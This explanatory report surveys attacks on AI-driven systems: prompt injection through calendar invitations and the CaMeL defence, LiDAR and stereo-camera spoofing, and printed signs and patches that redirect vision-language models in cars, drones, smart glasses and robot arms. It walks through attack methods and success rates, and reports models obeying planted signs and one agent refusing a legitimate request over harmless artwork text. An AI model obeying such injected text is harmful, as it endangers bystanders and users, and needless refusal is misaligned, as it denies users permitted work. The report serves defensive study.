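CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) works more like the defense that protects databases. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as using two language models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. The other extracts information from untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.

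Suppose a user asks the assistant to email Anna the times of next week's meetings. The planning model writes a program that fetches the events, has the second model extract the times, looks up Anna's address and sends the email. An instruction in one of the invitations can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the invitations. If the user only asks about upcoming events, the program contains no step that opens a window. Saying "thank you" afterwards doesn't add one, as long as the text of the invitations stays out of the planning model's history.

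An attacker could still try to change the information that passes through the program, such as the address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy, which could block an email to an address that came from an invitation. The check is ordinary code, so an attacker can't bypass it by writing instructions in the invitation.

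The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* and reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools. An undefended system completed 84%. Some requests are hard to plan in advance. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email from their manager says, the planning model can't plan the steps without seeing the email.

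Someone also has to write the policies. Zhang and colleagues had to write them for every kind of action in their tests and decide which parts of each tool's output to trust. They point out that such labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. CaMeL also can't stop the model that reads an invitation from repeating its false or abusive text in a summary for the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, some features of which make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

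These drawbacks seem acceptable for a home assistant. Few people need a calendar entry to determine whether a window opens, so a fixed plan would remove the most dangerous combination with little loss of function. An office agent that works through an inbox would lose much more.

### Evidence of use by criminals

Criminals already send malicious calendar invitations, but the known scams target people. Regen (2026), in *Google varnar*, reports a Google warning about fake entries claiming, for example, that a subscription is about to renew and that the victim must click a link or call a number to stop the payment. TechSpot's *PSA* describes a recent surge in phishing through work calendars. Criminals could use the same method to deliver instructions to assistants.

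There is little sign that attackers plant such instructions with any skill. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched an archive of public web pages, with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for text aimed at AI systems. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, and requests to stay away. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete files, mostly as crude experiments. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found a few recurring templates on real websites, with aims such as disruption, influencing reputations and protecting content. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used Yair's notification attack against real victims.

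The number of pages in Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects further growth because agents can now do more for an attacker and AI makes attacks easier to prepare. Without the number of pages, readers can't tell whether the increase means a handful of new cases or thousands.

A search of public web pages also can't find an instruction sent to one person's calendar. Google's classifiers check the emails and files that Gemini reads, so the company could count how many injections the classifiers block each month. It hasn't published that figure for Gemini, and without it, nobody outside the company can tell how closely the "very likely" ratings match the risk users face.

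## False distances in LiDAR and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing pictures from two lenses mounted side by side. Self-driving cars, drones and robots use such cameras because they cost less than LiDAR. In *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026), researchers used simple repeating patterns, such as stripes, to change the distance that stereo cameras estimated to real obstacles. The attack needs no machine learning, unlike patterns that hide a road sign from a car, which usually come from long optimization against a model.

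The team tested two standard matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. It also tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. With the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of exposure was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving program. The attack also worked at up to 40 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator. These are the most striking results, and they don't show how often an attempt would fail.

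According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (2026), a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the software then placed part of the car closer than it was. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

### Why stripes confuse a stereo camera

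A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, while a distant one hardly moves. The size of this shift in pixels is called the disparity, d, and the distance Z follows from it:

Z = fB/d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. If f is 700 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, then fB is 84, so a disparity of 8.4 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

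To find the disparity, the software takes a small patch of the left picture and looks for the best match along the same row of the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes this as choosing the d with the lowest matching cost, C(x, d), for each pixel x. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n. Several disparities therefore fit almost equally well. Suppose the pattern in the example repeats every four pixels and the software picks a neighbouring match:

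| Match | Disparity | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.4 pixels | 10 m |
| Four pixels too few | 4.4 pixels | 19.1 m |
| Four pixels too many | 12.4 pixels | 6.8 m |

The same mismatch adds nine metres in one direction but removes only three in the other, because distance depends on 1/d. A car can brake unnecessarily if an obstacle seems too close, or too late if it seems too far away.

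When several matches between the two pictures are almost equally good, tiny differences determine which one the system chooses. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace this weakness to how cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. They report that an attacker can use these effects to finely control the estimated distance.

Plain repeated patterns can be enough to fool a stereo model, but they don't always work. When the *DepthVanish* researchers put one on a patch 7 metres away, the model estimated its distance at 7.1 metres, which suggests that the choice of pattern and system matters. They then optimized the pattern instead. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) also optimized a texture to fool stereo models. An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), used bright lights that the software mistook for a single object,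 which created a false obstacle nearby.

Existing defences did not stop the new attack, so the team changed the matching software to recognise when several candidates look alike and to suppress the resulting distance errors. The team also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeated patterns. These changes deal with the cause, which training on more examples of stripes does not, and they should also help with ordinary fences.

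### How LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR sensor sends out a laser pulse and times how long the reflection takes to return. The distance is

Z = cΔt/2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the measured time. The formula divides by two because the light travels to the object and back. Light covers about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so a reflection after 100 nanoseconds means that the object is 15 metres away. By repeating this in many directions, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of measured points.

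An attacker with a laser can send a false return. A pulse that arrives 33 nanoseconds after the sensor fires produces a point about 5 metres away, and enough points, suitably arranged, look like a car or a wall. A false pulse stronger than the real reflection can replace it. An attacker can also hide an object by moving its points elsewhere, or by flooding the sensor with pulses so that the points scatter at random.

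An attacker who records a LiDAR pulse and sends it back can only create false obstacles farther from a car's sensor than the attacker's own device, because the reply can't arrive sooner than a reflection from that device would. To create a nearer obstacle, the attacker has to predict when and in which direction the sensor will fire.

### From added points to moving cars

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes attempts to fool Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The researchers first replayed laser attacks, which added points to the LiDAR data, but Apollo never detected an obstacle, even when they tried different shapes. They then optimized the arrangement of the points against Apollo's neural network, which raised the success rate to about 75%. They tested this by recording the points their laser produced in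 a sensor and adding them to data from real streets, not by attacking a moving car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that didn't require knowledge of the model.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside system that could follow a LiDAR sensor on a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. In the earlier physical tests by other teams that they list, vehicles moved at no more than 5 km/h and attackers were at most 15 metres away. In their own main test, a person drove towards a pedestrian standing beside a private road while the system tried to hide the pedestrian. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian, with the attack figures measured at 60 km/h:

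| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Livox sensor's software nearly always detected the pedestrian between 10 and 60 metres away, but nearly always failed to do so during the attack. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately, so detecting the pedestrian at 15 metres would be too late.

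With the AT128, the software missed the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres about half the time whether or not the attack was running, so the 50% success rate reported at that range isn't evidence of any effect. Farther away, the attack clearly worked. The two sensors also used different detection programs, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the sensors.

The team also attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack hid the inflatable car from the sensor, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist and stayed there until the attack ended. This vehicle carried an older sensor with a predictable firing pattern. The team demonstrated a LiDAR attack at 60 km/h and a crash under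 software control, but in separate tests. Commercial robotaxis may also have their own defences. Before publishing, the team warned companies that use LiDAR.

### What newer sensors prevent

Many newer LiDAR sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses. If a sensor shifted each pulse by up to 100 nanoseconds, the points of an attacker's fake wall would scatter over a depth of 15 metres. In Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, Takami Sato explains that injecting a chosen shape works only on first-generation sensors. An attacker can still flood a newer sensor with pulses without knowing its timing, and Sato's team hid five cars this way.

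Some sensors also use pulse fingerprinting. Two of the sensors that Sato and colleagues tested send a pair of pulses with a varying gap for each measurement and reject returns that don't match. Against two fingerprinted models, the ordinary flood removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. The team then concentrated the attack's pulses on the moments when the sensor scanned the target, which removed at least 96% of the points and hid a parked car from one of the sensors 98% of the time. A third model's fingerprint was so simple that even the ordinary flood got past it.

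Newer sensors therefore largely prevent attackers from making false objects appear, but attackers can still hide real ones, though with more difficulty. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDAR sensors from interfering with each other. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and it could also shorten the sensor's range.

Sato and colleagues suggest that a car could recognise a flood of random points by its unusual scatter and slow down. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder, because the jammed point cloud contains little except noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) instead works from the full waveform, a more detailed record of the light that reaches the sensor. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) manipulated LiDAR output with electromagnetic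 interference rather than light.

### Mirrors

An attacker can also redirect the sensor's own pulses with a mirror. Fingerprinting is unlikely to reject these pulses, because the sensor did emit them. Suppose a pulse hits a mirror 5 metres away, bounces to a wall 7 metres from the mirror and returns by the same route. The round trip is 24 metres, so the sensor records a point 12 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The wall seems to be behind the mirror, where there may be only road.

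If a mirror deflects a LiDAR pulse so that none of it returns to the sensor, the sensor reports no object. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) lists this as a general limitation of LiDAR, along with transparent and absorbent materials.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with ordinary flat mirrors. A mirror placed in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle they tried. The software marked the area as free space, although the cone and the mirror were both obstacles. The car was stationary in this test, so the result doesn't show whether an approaching car would have detected the cone in time.

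The team tested false obstacles on a self-driving car running Autoware. The software identified a non-existent car with 65% confidence when the team used a medium-sized group of mirrors, and 74% with a larger group. The real car, travelling at 8 km/h, stopped for the false obstacle at all three mirror angles. In simulation, a following car with simple control software rear-ended the stopped car.

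### A robot's estimate of its own position

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, the software compares the latest point cloud with an earlier one or a map and looks for the movement that best aligns them. An attacker can distort the resulting position estimate even if the robot detects every obstacle correctly.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for places where scan matching is easiest to mislead. (SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping.) The software improves its position estimate in steps, each calculated as

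δT = H⁻¹b

Here b measures how far the two point clouds are out of alignment, and H measures how firmly the surroundings fix the position in each direction. In a simplified example, walls beside a robot might fix its sideways position with a strength of 100, while a few distant objects fix its position along the road with a strength of 2. False points that pull with a strength of 10 would shift the estimate by 0.1 metres sideways but by 5 metres along the road.

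A robot surrounded by buildings has useful points in many directions, and a single attacker can alter only some of them. In an open area, the few useful points may all lie in one direction. In simulation, flooding the sensor from a random location caused an average error of about 1 metre, compared with 14 metres when the team's method chose the location.

The team then attacked a LiDAR sensor on a moving ground vehicle outdoors and ran three common localization programs on the data:

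| Program | Position error when the attacker hid real points | Position error when the attacker added a false wall |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

All six errors are far larger than the 0.74 metres that can take a car to the edge of its lane on a motorway. But the test conditions helped the attacker, who knew the route in advance, because the programs relied on LiDAR alone and the team limited the sensor's range to 50 metres, which removed distant landmarks. The table lists errors in the estimated position, not how far a vehicle left its path.

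*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many landmarks. The attacker adds a false wall and repeatedly changes its distance from the robot, in steps small enough that the software still tries to match the wall from one scan to the next. The wall is also shaped so that the errors it causes add up in one direction instead of cancelling. In simulations with 100 attacker positions on each of three routes, 87.2% of attempts caused an error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

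In an indoor experiment with a real sensor, the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs tested. This rate comes from running the programs 100 times on each recording with different random settings, not from 100 separate physical attacks. The experiment used an older sensor, and the team expects newer ones with random timing or fingerprinting to limit the attack.

### When sensor fusion helps

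Two of the three programs defeated indoors, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combined LiDAR with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A false wall does not affect an inertial sensor, but both programs still estimated the position incorrectly.

A common way to combine two estimates is to weight each by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose LiDAR is normally accurate to 0.05 metres and satellite positioning to 1 metre. LiDAR then gets a weight of 400 and satellite positioning a weight of 1. If an attacker shifts the LiDAR estimate by 4 metres, the combined estimate moves by

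4 × 400/401 ≈ 3.99 metres

The second sensor corrects only a centimetre of the error because the system gives it so little weight. But the two estimates differ by 4 metres, about four times the normal difference, so a system that compares them before combining them could detect the attack. It would probably not detect a shift of 0.74 metres, which is within the normal error of satellite positioning but can be enough to move a vehicle out of its lane.

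ISD-SLAM, the defence proposed in *D-SLAMSpoof*, makes such a comparison. It calculates the robot's movement separately from inertial data and checks whether the direction and speed agree with the LiDAR estimate:

D = w₁·E(direction) + w₂·E(speed)

The two E terms measure the disagreement, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If D exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores LiDAR and navigates by its inertial sensors until the attack ends, then restarts the LiDAR program. In simulation, the method detected 97% of the position errors caused by the attack, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It needs no new hardware and no access to the raw waveform, which commercial sensors rarely provide.

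The inertial estimate becomes less accurate the longer the robot relies on it, so this defense works better against short attacks than long ones. Nagata and colleagues also found it difficult to choose the weights for an unknown route. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the check and shifted the position slowly enough to keep D below the threshold.

In a test by Yahia and colleagues, a thermal camera showed no separate object where LiDAR readings indicated a car, and it revealed a mirror that hid a cone. However, thermal contrast can disappear on a hot day, and thermal images are often too coarse to show a small or distant mirror. Attackers can also target thermal cameras, as heise reports in *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*.

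When two sensors disagree, the car still has to decide what to do. By fooling just one sensor, an attacker can stop a car that brakes when either reports an obstacle, or hide an obstacle from a car that brakes only when both do. Slowing down while the sensors disagree is a reasonable compromise, but an attacker could still use it to delay traffic.

Additional sensors help least when one attack affects them all. Both lenses of a stereo camera capture the same stripes, so one image can't be used to correct the other. Several LiDAR sensors on one car may not provide much protection either. According to Sato and colleagues, each usually scans a different area to avoid interference, so an attacker may need to flood only one of them to hide a pedestrian.

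## Signs and patches that redirect robots, drones and cars

A robot with working sensors can still go the wrong way if the model that chooses its actions follows words in the scene. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put readable signs in view of drones and cars that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. In one example, pedestrians were crossing in front of a car run by DriveLM, a research driving agent, with GPT-4o as its model. The agent correctly chose to stop when a sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed", but chose to drive on after the team changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign.

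This is indirect prompt injection on a printed sign. Like the calendar invitation, it works because the model has no separate channel for instructions. The attack can succeed even when the model reads the sign correctly, unlike adversarial stickers on a stop sign, which have to cause a misreading.

The attacker in this study can't touch the vehicle or its software and doesn't know the model's weights, but can query the same model beforehand and see its answers. The attacker also knows the developer's written instructions to the model. Burbano and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak. Knowing them is still a real advantage, because the attack takes keywords from the instructions. In one test, a drone was looking for a particular police force's patrol car. The attack's search produced a label with that force's name,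 which made the drone accept a civilian car.

### Searching for words and colours together

The attacker knows roughly where the vehicle will be but not exactly what its camera will see, so one sign has to work in many pictures. The program looks for the sign π that produces the wanted answer in as many of n pictures as possible:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Here π is the sign, including its wording and appearance, and g adds it to picture Iᵢ. The developer's instructions are p, f is the model's answer, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

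There are too many possible signs to test them all. Even with only ten phrases, and 256 levels for each of the three colour values of the letters and the background, there are 10 × 256⁶ combinations, or about 2.8 quadrillion. The search therefore has two stages. First, a second language model generates short commands, the program tests each one in high-contrast colours, and the language model uses the results to generate better ones. The program then draws random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful, and makes similar combinations more likely in the next round.

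The three "Go Onward" and "Proceed" pictures are weak evidence by themselves, because a model can give different answers to the same picture. A test that switched off each half of the search is more informative. These are the success rates against GPT-4o:

| Task | Optimised colours, other wording | Searched wording, plain colours | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
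| Driving (command to proceed) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

Wording mattered most for tracking, while the landing attack needed both wording and colour. Burbano and colleagues don't identify what makes a colour combination work. Legibility probably doesn't fully explain it, since plain black and white is already easy to read. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of phrase rather than colour, because the team tested every phrase in its list with plain colours, while the full search could select the best one.

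### Results on drones, cars and a small vehicle

In the landing test, the attacker wanted a drone to choose a crowded roof over an empty one. In the driving test, the attacker tried to trigger a dangerous command, such as driving on or turning while people were crossing. The team ran a separate search for GPT-4o and for InternVL, a smaller open model, and compared the results with SceneTAP, an earlier method that has a model plan the text and its position for one picture at a time.

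| Test | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

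The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, but the highest figure in its results table is 92.5%. On the new driving pictures, InternVL gave the attacker's answer 33.1% of the time even with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. With GPT-4o, nearly all the wrong answers were due to the sign.

The signs kept working in new scenes because the search had used many pictures. When the team optimised a sign for each landing picture, success against GPT-4o rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. A simulated rain filter left the landing rate for GPT-4o at 72%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also redirected the driving agent in individual examples, so bystanders may not understand a sign that redirects the agent.

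Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean success on new pictures. They did not test whether a sign made for one model also works on the other. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, later reproduced the rooftop attack in a single example, on an agent built on Qwen.

Most of these tests scored answers to still pictures. In one simulation, however, the drone flew until it landed, and its view changed as it moved. It always chose the safe roof when the sign was absent, but landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

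The team also printed signs for a test in which one small robot car blocked another's path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to move in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the blocking car and 92.5% with it beside the route. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The paper's headline figure of at least 87% therefore applies only to GPT-4o. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk of a collision but still ended with the conclusion that the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward".

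These rates measure how often the model gave a wrong command in response to photographs taken by the robot's camera. The team did not count collisions. The car had one front camera, an off-the-shelf model and no LiDAR to detect the obstacle independently. The test also included no separate emergency braking or memory of earlier frames. A commercial vehicle may have all three, as well as a model trained specifically for driving, which Burbano and colleagues left to future work. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that such models are still too slow for most safety-critical control and that carmakers mainly use them in supporting roles.

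### When the attacker doesn't know the question

Ling and colleagues dropped CHAI's assumption that the attacker knows the prompt the vehicle will give its model. Their attacker can't query the deployed system and knows little more than its name. The name is useful because the models they tried were more likely to follow text that addressed them by their assigned name. The attacker chooses phrases in advance that models read reliably, then looks for a place in the surroundings where the model is likely to pay attention to them. Ling and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 98% across ten models in simulation, and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera.

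Smart glasses have the same weakness, but here the wearer carries out the wrong action. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes in indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's glasses and gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models. The notes were meant to make a model refuse a request, point the wearer away from an exit, deny that there were stairs ahead, use offensive language, describe a person unfairly or slant a summary of an event. The exit attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the note.

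Distance had the largest effect of the conditions tested. Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, followed the notes in 66.7% of cases at one metre and 28.6% at 2.5 metres. GPT-4o's rate fell from 26.2% to zero. The abstract gives 60% as the highest success rate in real settings, but in bright photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B followed every note about refusals, exits and stairs. Claude Haiku's highest rate for any of the six goals was 23%.

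Li and colleagues also tried notes written in languages the wearer might not know and in ink that is invisible under normal light. Their results apply only to the models, since they did not test the assistant that runs on the glasses.

### Notes beside a sorting robot

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, examined which kinds of wording work. They photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a blue basket, vegetables in a green one and everything else in a red one, with a printed note below the baskets. They tested every combination of 21 texts (20 hostile and one harmless greeting), three layouts, three styles of command and three models ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The models planned from still photographs, and no robot carried out the plans.

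An attack succeeded if the model chose the item and basket the note called for. This happened in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused an error. Averaged over the three commands, the kinds of note compare as follows:

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label for a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
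| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Order or notice from a supposed authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |

A more detailed command did not protect the robot. The first style of command named the basket, the second named the basket and the fruit, and the third stated the whole sorting rule. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when given the third style, with attack success rates of 31.8% and 41.2%. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the command already contained a rule to replace.

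The models' written explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues therefore split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(attack succeeds, given a mention)

For GPT-4o this is 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27%, and for Gemini 52.1% × 56.4% ≈ 29%. Gemini mentioned the notes more often but followed a smaller share of them. Qwen was lowest on both, at 24.2% and 20.7%. The explanations are imperfect evidence of how a model decided, because the required format put them after the choice of basket. A model that doesn't mention a note may still have read it.

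Qwen's resistance may not extend to other tasks. In the smart-glasses study, Qwen3-VL-30B, a model of similar size from the same family, followed the notes about exits in 96% of photographs.

The rates are also much lower than CHAI's for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that CHAI optimised its signs. Another is that every command here named the right basket or gave the rule for finding it, so the note had to contradict the operator. A drone told to find a safe roof hasn't been told which roof is safe, so a sign can give a false answer without contradicting the command.

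Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. The first warns the model to ignore text in the scene, the second has the same model check the finished plan in a separate call, and the third covers all detected text with a plain colour before the model receives the picture.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
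| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting when the note was harmless. But sorting doesn't require reading, and a robot that can't see text can't find a numbered shelf or tell two medicines apart. The team also didn't design notes to get past the defences, for example with lettering that the text detector would miss.

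### Wet paint and hostile signs

A robot should sometimes act on text it sees, even when that text contradicts the user. In a demonstration by Chang and colleagues, a user asked a small robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. An agent based on GPT-4o ignored the warning and planned the move. In a second scene, the same agent refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained a phrase that sounded like an instruction.

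A robot can't tell from a sign's wording alone whether to follow it. A "turn right" sign is helpful if the road ahead is blocked, irrelevant if it belongs to a car park, and dangerous if it leads off a cliff. Chang and colleagues therefore classify signs by their consequences. A sign is helpful if following it makes the robot's plan satisfy the safety rules, and misleading if following it breaks those rules or departs from what the user wanted. This classification is difficult to apply because the robot has to predict the consequences before it acts.

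Ignoring all signs is also a failure, because some signs are helpful. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the helpful text. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading text and 65.0% of the helpful text.

Their filter calls a model three times. The first call transcribes all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules to classify them as helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, based on the sign if it is helpful and on the user's request if it isn't.

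The most detailed test used a photo-editing agent built on GPT-4o. The helpful texts were copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. The agent counted as following a text if its plan was closer to the text's instruction than to the user's. The figures below are averages over seven ways of presenting the text, such as adding a warning or falsely announcing that the user's task was finished.

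| Defence | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 50.4% |
| Text extracted by ordinary text-recognition software | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Text transcribed by a vision-language model | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| Removal of all embedded instructions and warnings | 0% | 0% |
| Three-call filter | 2.2% | 93.3% |

The filter did well at separating misleading text from helpful text, which agents would lose if all text were removed. Chang and colleagues report that, across photo editing and a household robot task that used still pictures, agents with the filter followed misleading text 2.46% of the time on average, and most models followed more than 95% of helpful text. DeepSeek was an exception, following only 38% of helpful text in one comparison.

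There is much less evidence from physical robots. The filter handled the wet paint and the artwork correctly, but only in one demonstration each, and the driving examples were edited street photographs. Three calls in a row may also take too long for a moving car.

An attacker could also write text aimed at the filter, because the transcribed text becomes part of the input to the second call. When the text falsely stated that the task was finished, the share of helpful instructions followed dropped to 80.7%. Chang and colleagues warn that text in an authoritative tone, which the sorting study found most effective, could exploit the models' tendency to comply. They argue that an attacker would have to deceive both the transcription and the judgment, which should be harder than deceiving one model. A test against people trying to deceive both would be stronger evidence.

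Li and colleagues built a simpler filter for smart glasses. A language model scores how likely each piece of text is to be a hostile instruction, and the filter blurs only the high-scoring pieces. This cut the three 100% attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-235B to between 11.5% and 15.3%. Li and colleagues expect most useful text to survive but give no figures, so the two filters can't be compared on the wet-paint problem.

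Both filters are designed for text. Chang and colleagues also used PGD to add faint noise that made a Qwen-based photo editor carry out a misleading instruction 94.2% of the time. This attack still succeeded 56.2% of the time against the three-call filter, but only 3.6% of the time after ordinary JPEG compression. The noise hardly worked on models it was not made for, and it is more practical in an uploaded file than in a room, where an attacker can use a printed patch instead.

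### Patches that change a robot's movements

The drones and cars in CHAI first produce a written decision, which other software carries out. A vision-language-action model instead turns a camera image and an instruction directly into movements. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues attacked one such model, OpenVLA, with small colourful patches that contained no readable text.

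At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven values for a robot arm: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model divides the range of each position and rotation value into 256 bins and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. An ordinary attack that makes the model pick any wrong bin may achieve little, since the neighbouring bin produces almost the same movement. The team therefore aimed for the end of the range farthest from the correct movement:

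minimise over δ: E[ Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − aᵢ)² ]

Here δ is the patch, aᵢ is the value of movement i farthest from the correct one, and ŷᵢ is the average of the bins, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a movement can range from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, so the attacker aims for −1. If the model gives 0.3 a probability of 60% and −1 a probability of 40%, the weighted average is −0.22. The model would still pick 0.3, but the attacker can see from the average that the patch is shifting the prediction toward −1. The team also rotated and skewed the patch during optimization so that it would work from different camera views.

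In simulation, the strongest patches made the robot fail every task. The robot failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The paper's main results don't include a failure rate for the real arm without a patch, so some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

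Later attacks worked better on real arms and required less information about the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a different team, led by Xiaofei Wang. The attacker sees only the beginning of a task, 40 frames by default, and has to prepare one fixed patch for the rest. The program finds where in the image the model's attention is highest, then optimises a patch there to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm's path bend sharply. On a real arm, the rate of completed tasks fell from 72% to 12% in one comparison and from 58% to 8% in another, with 50 trials per condition. The attacker still needs information from inside the model, such as its attention values.

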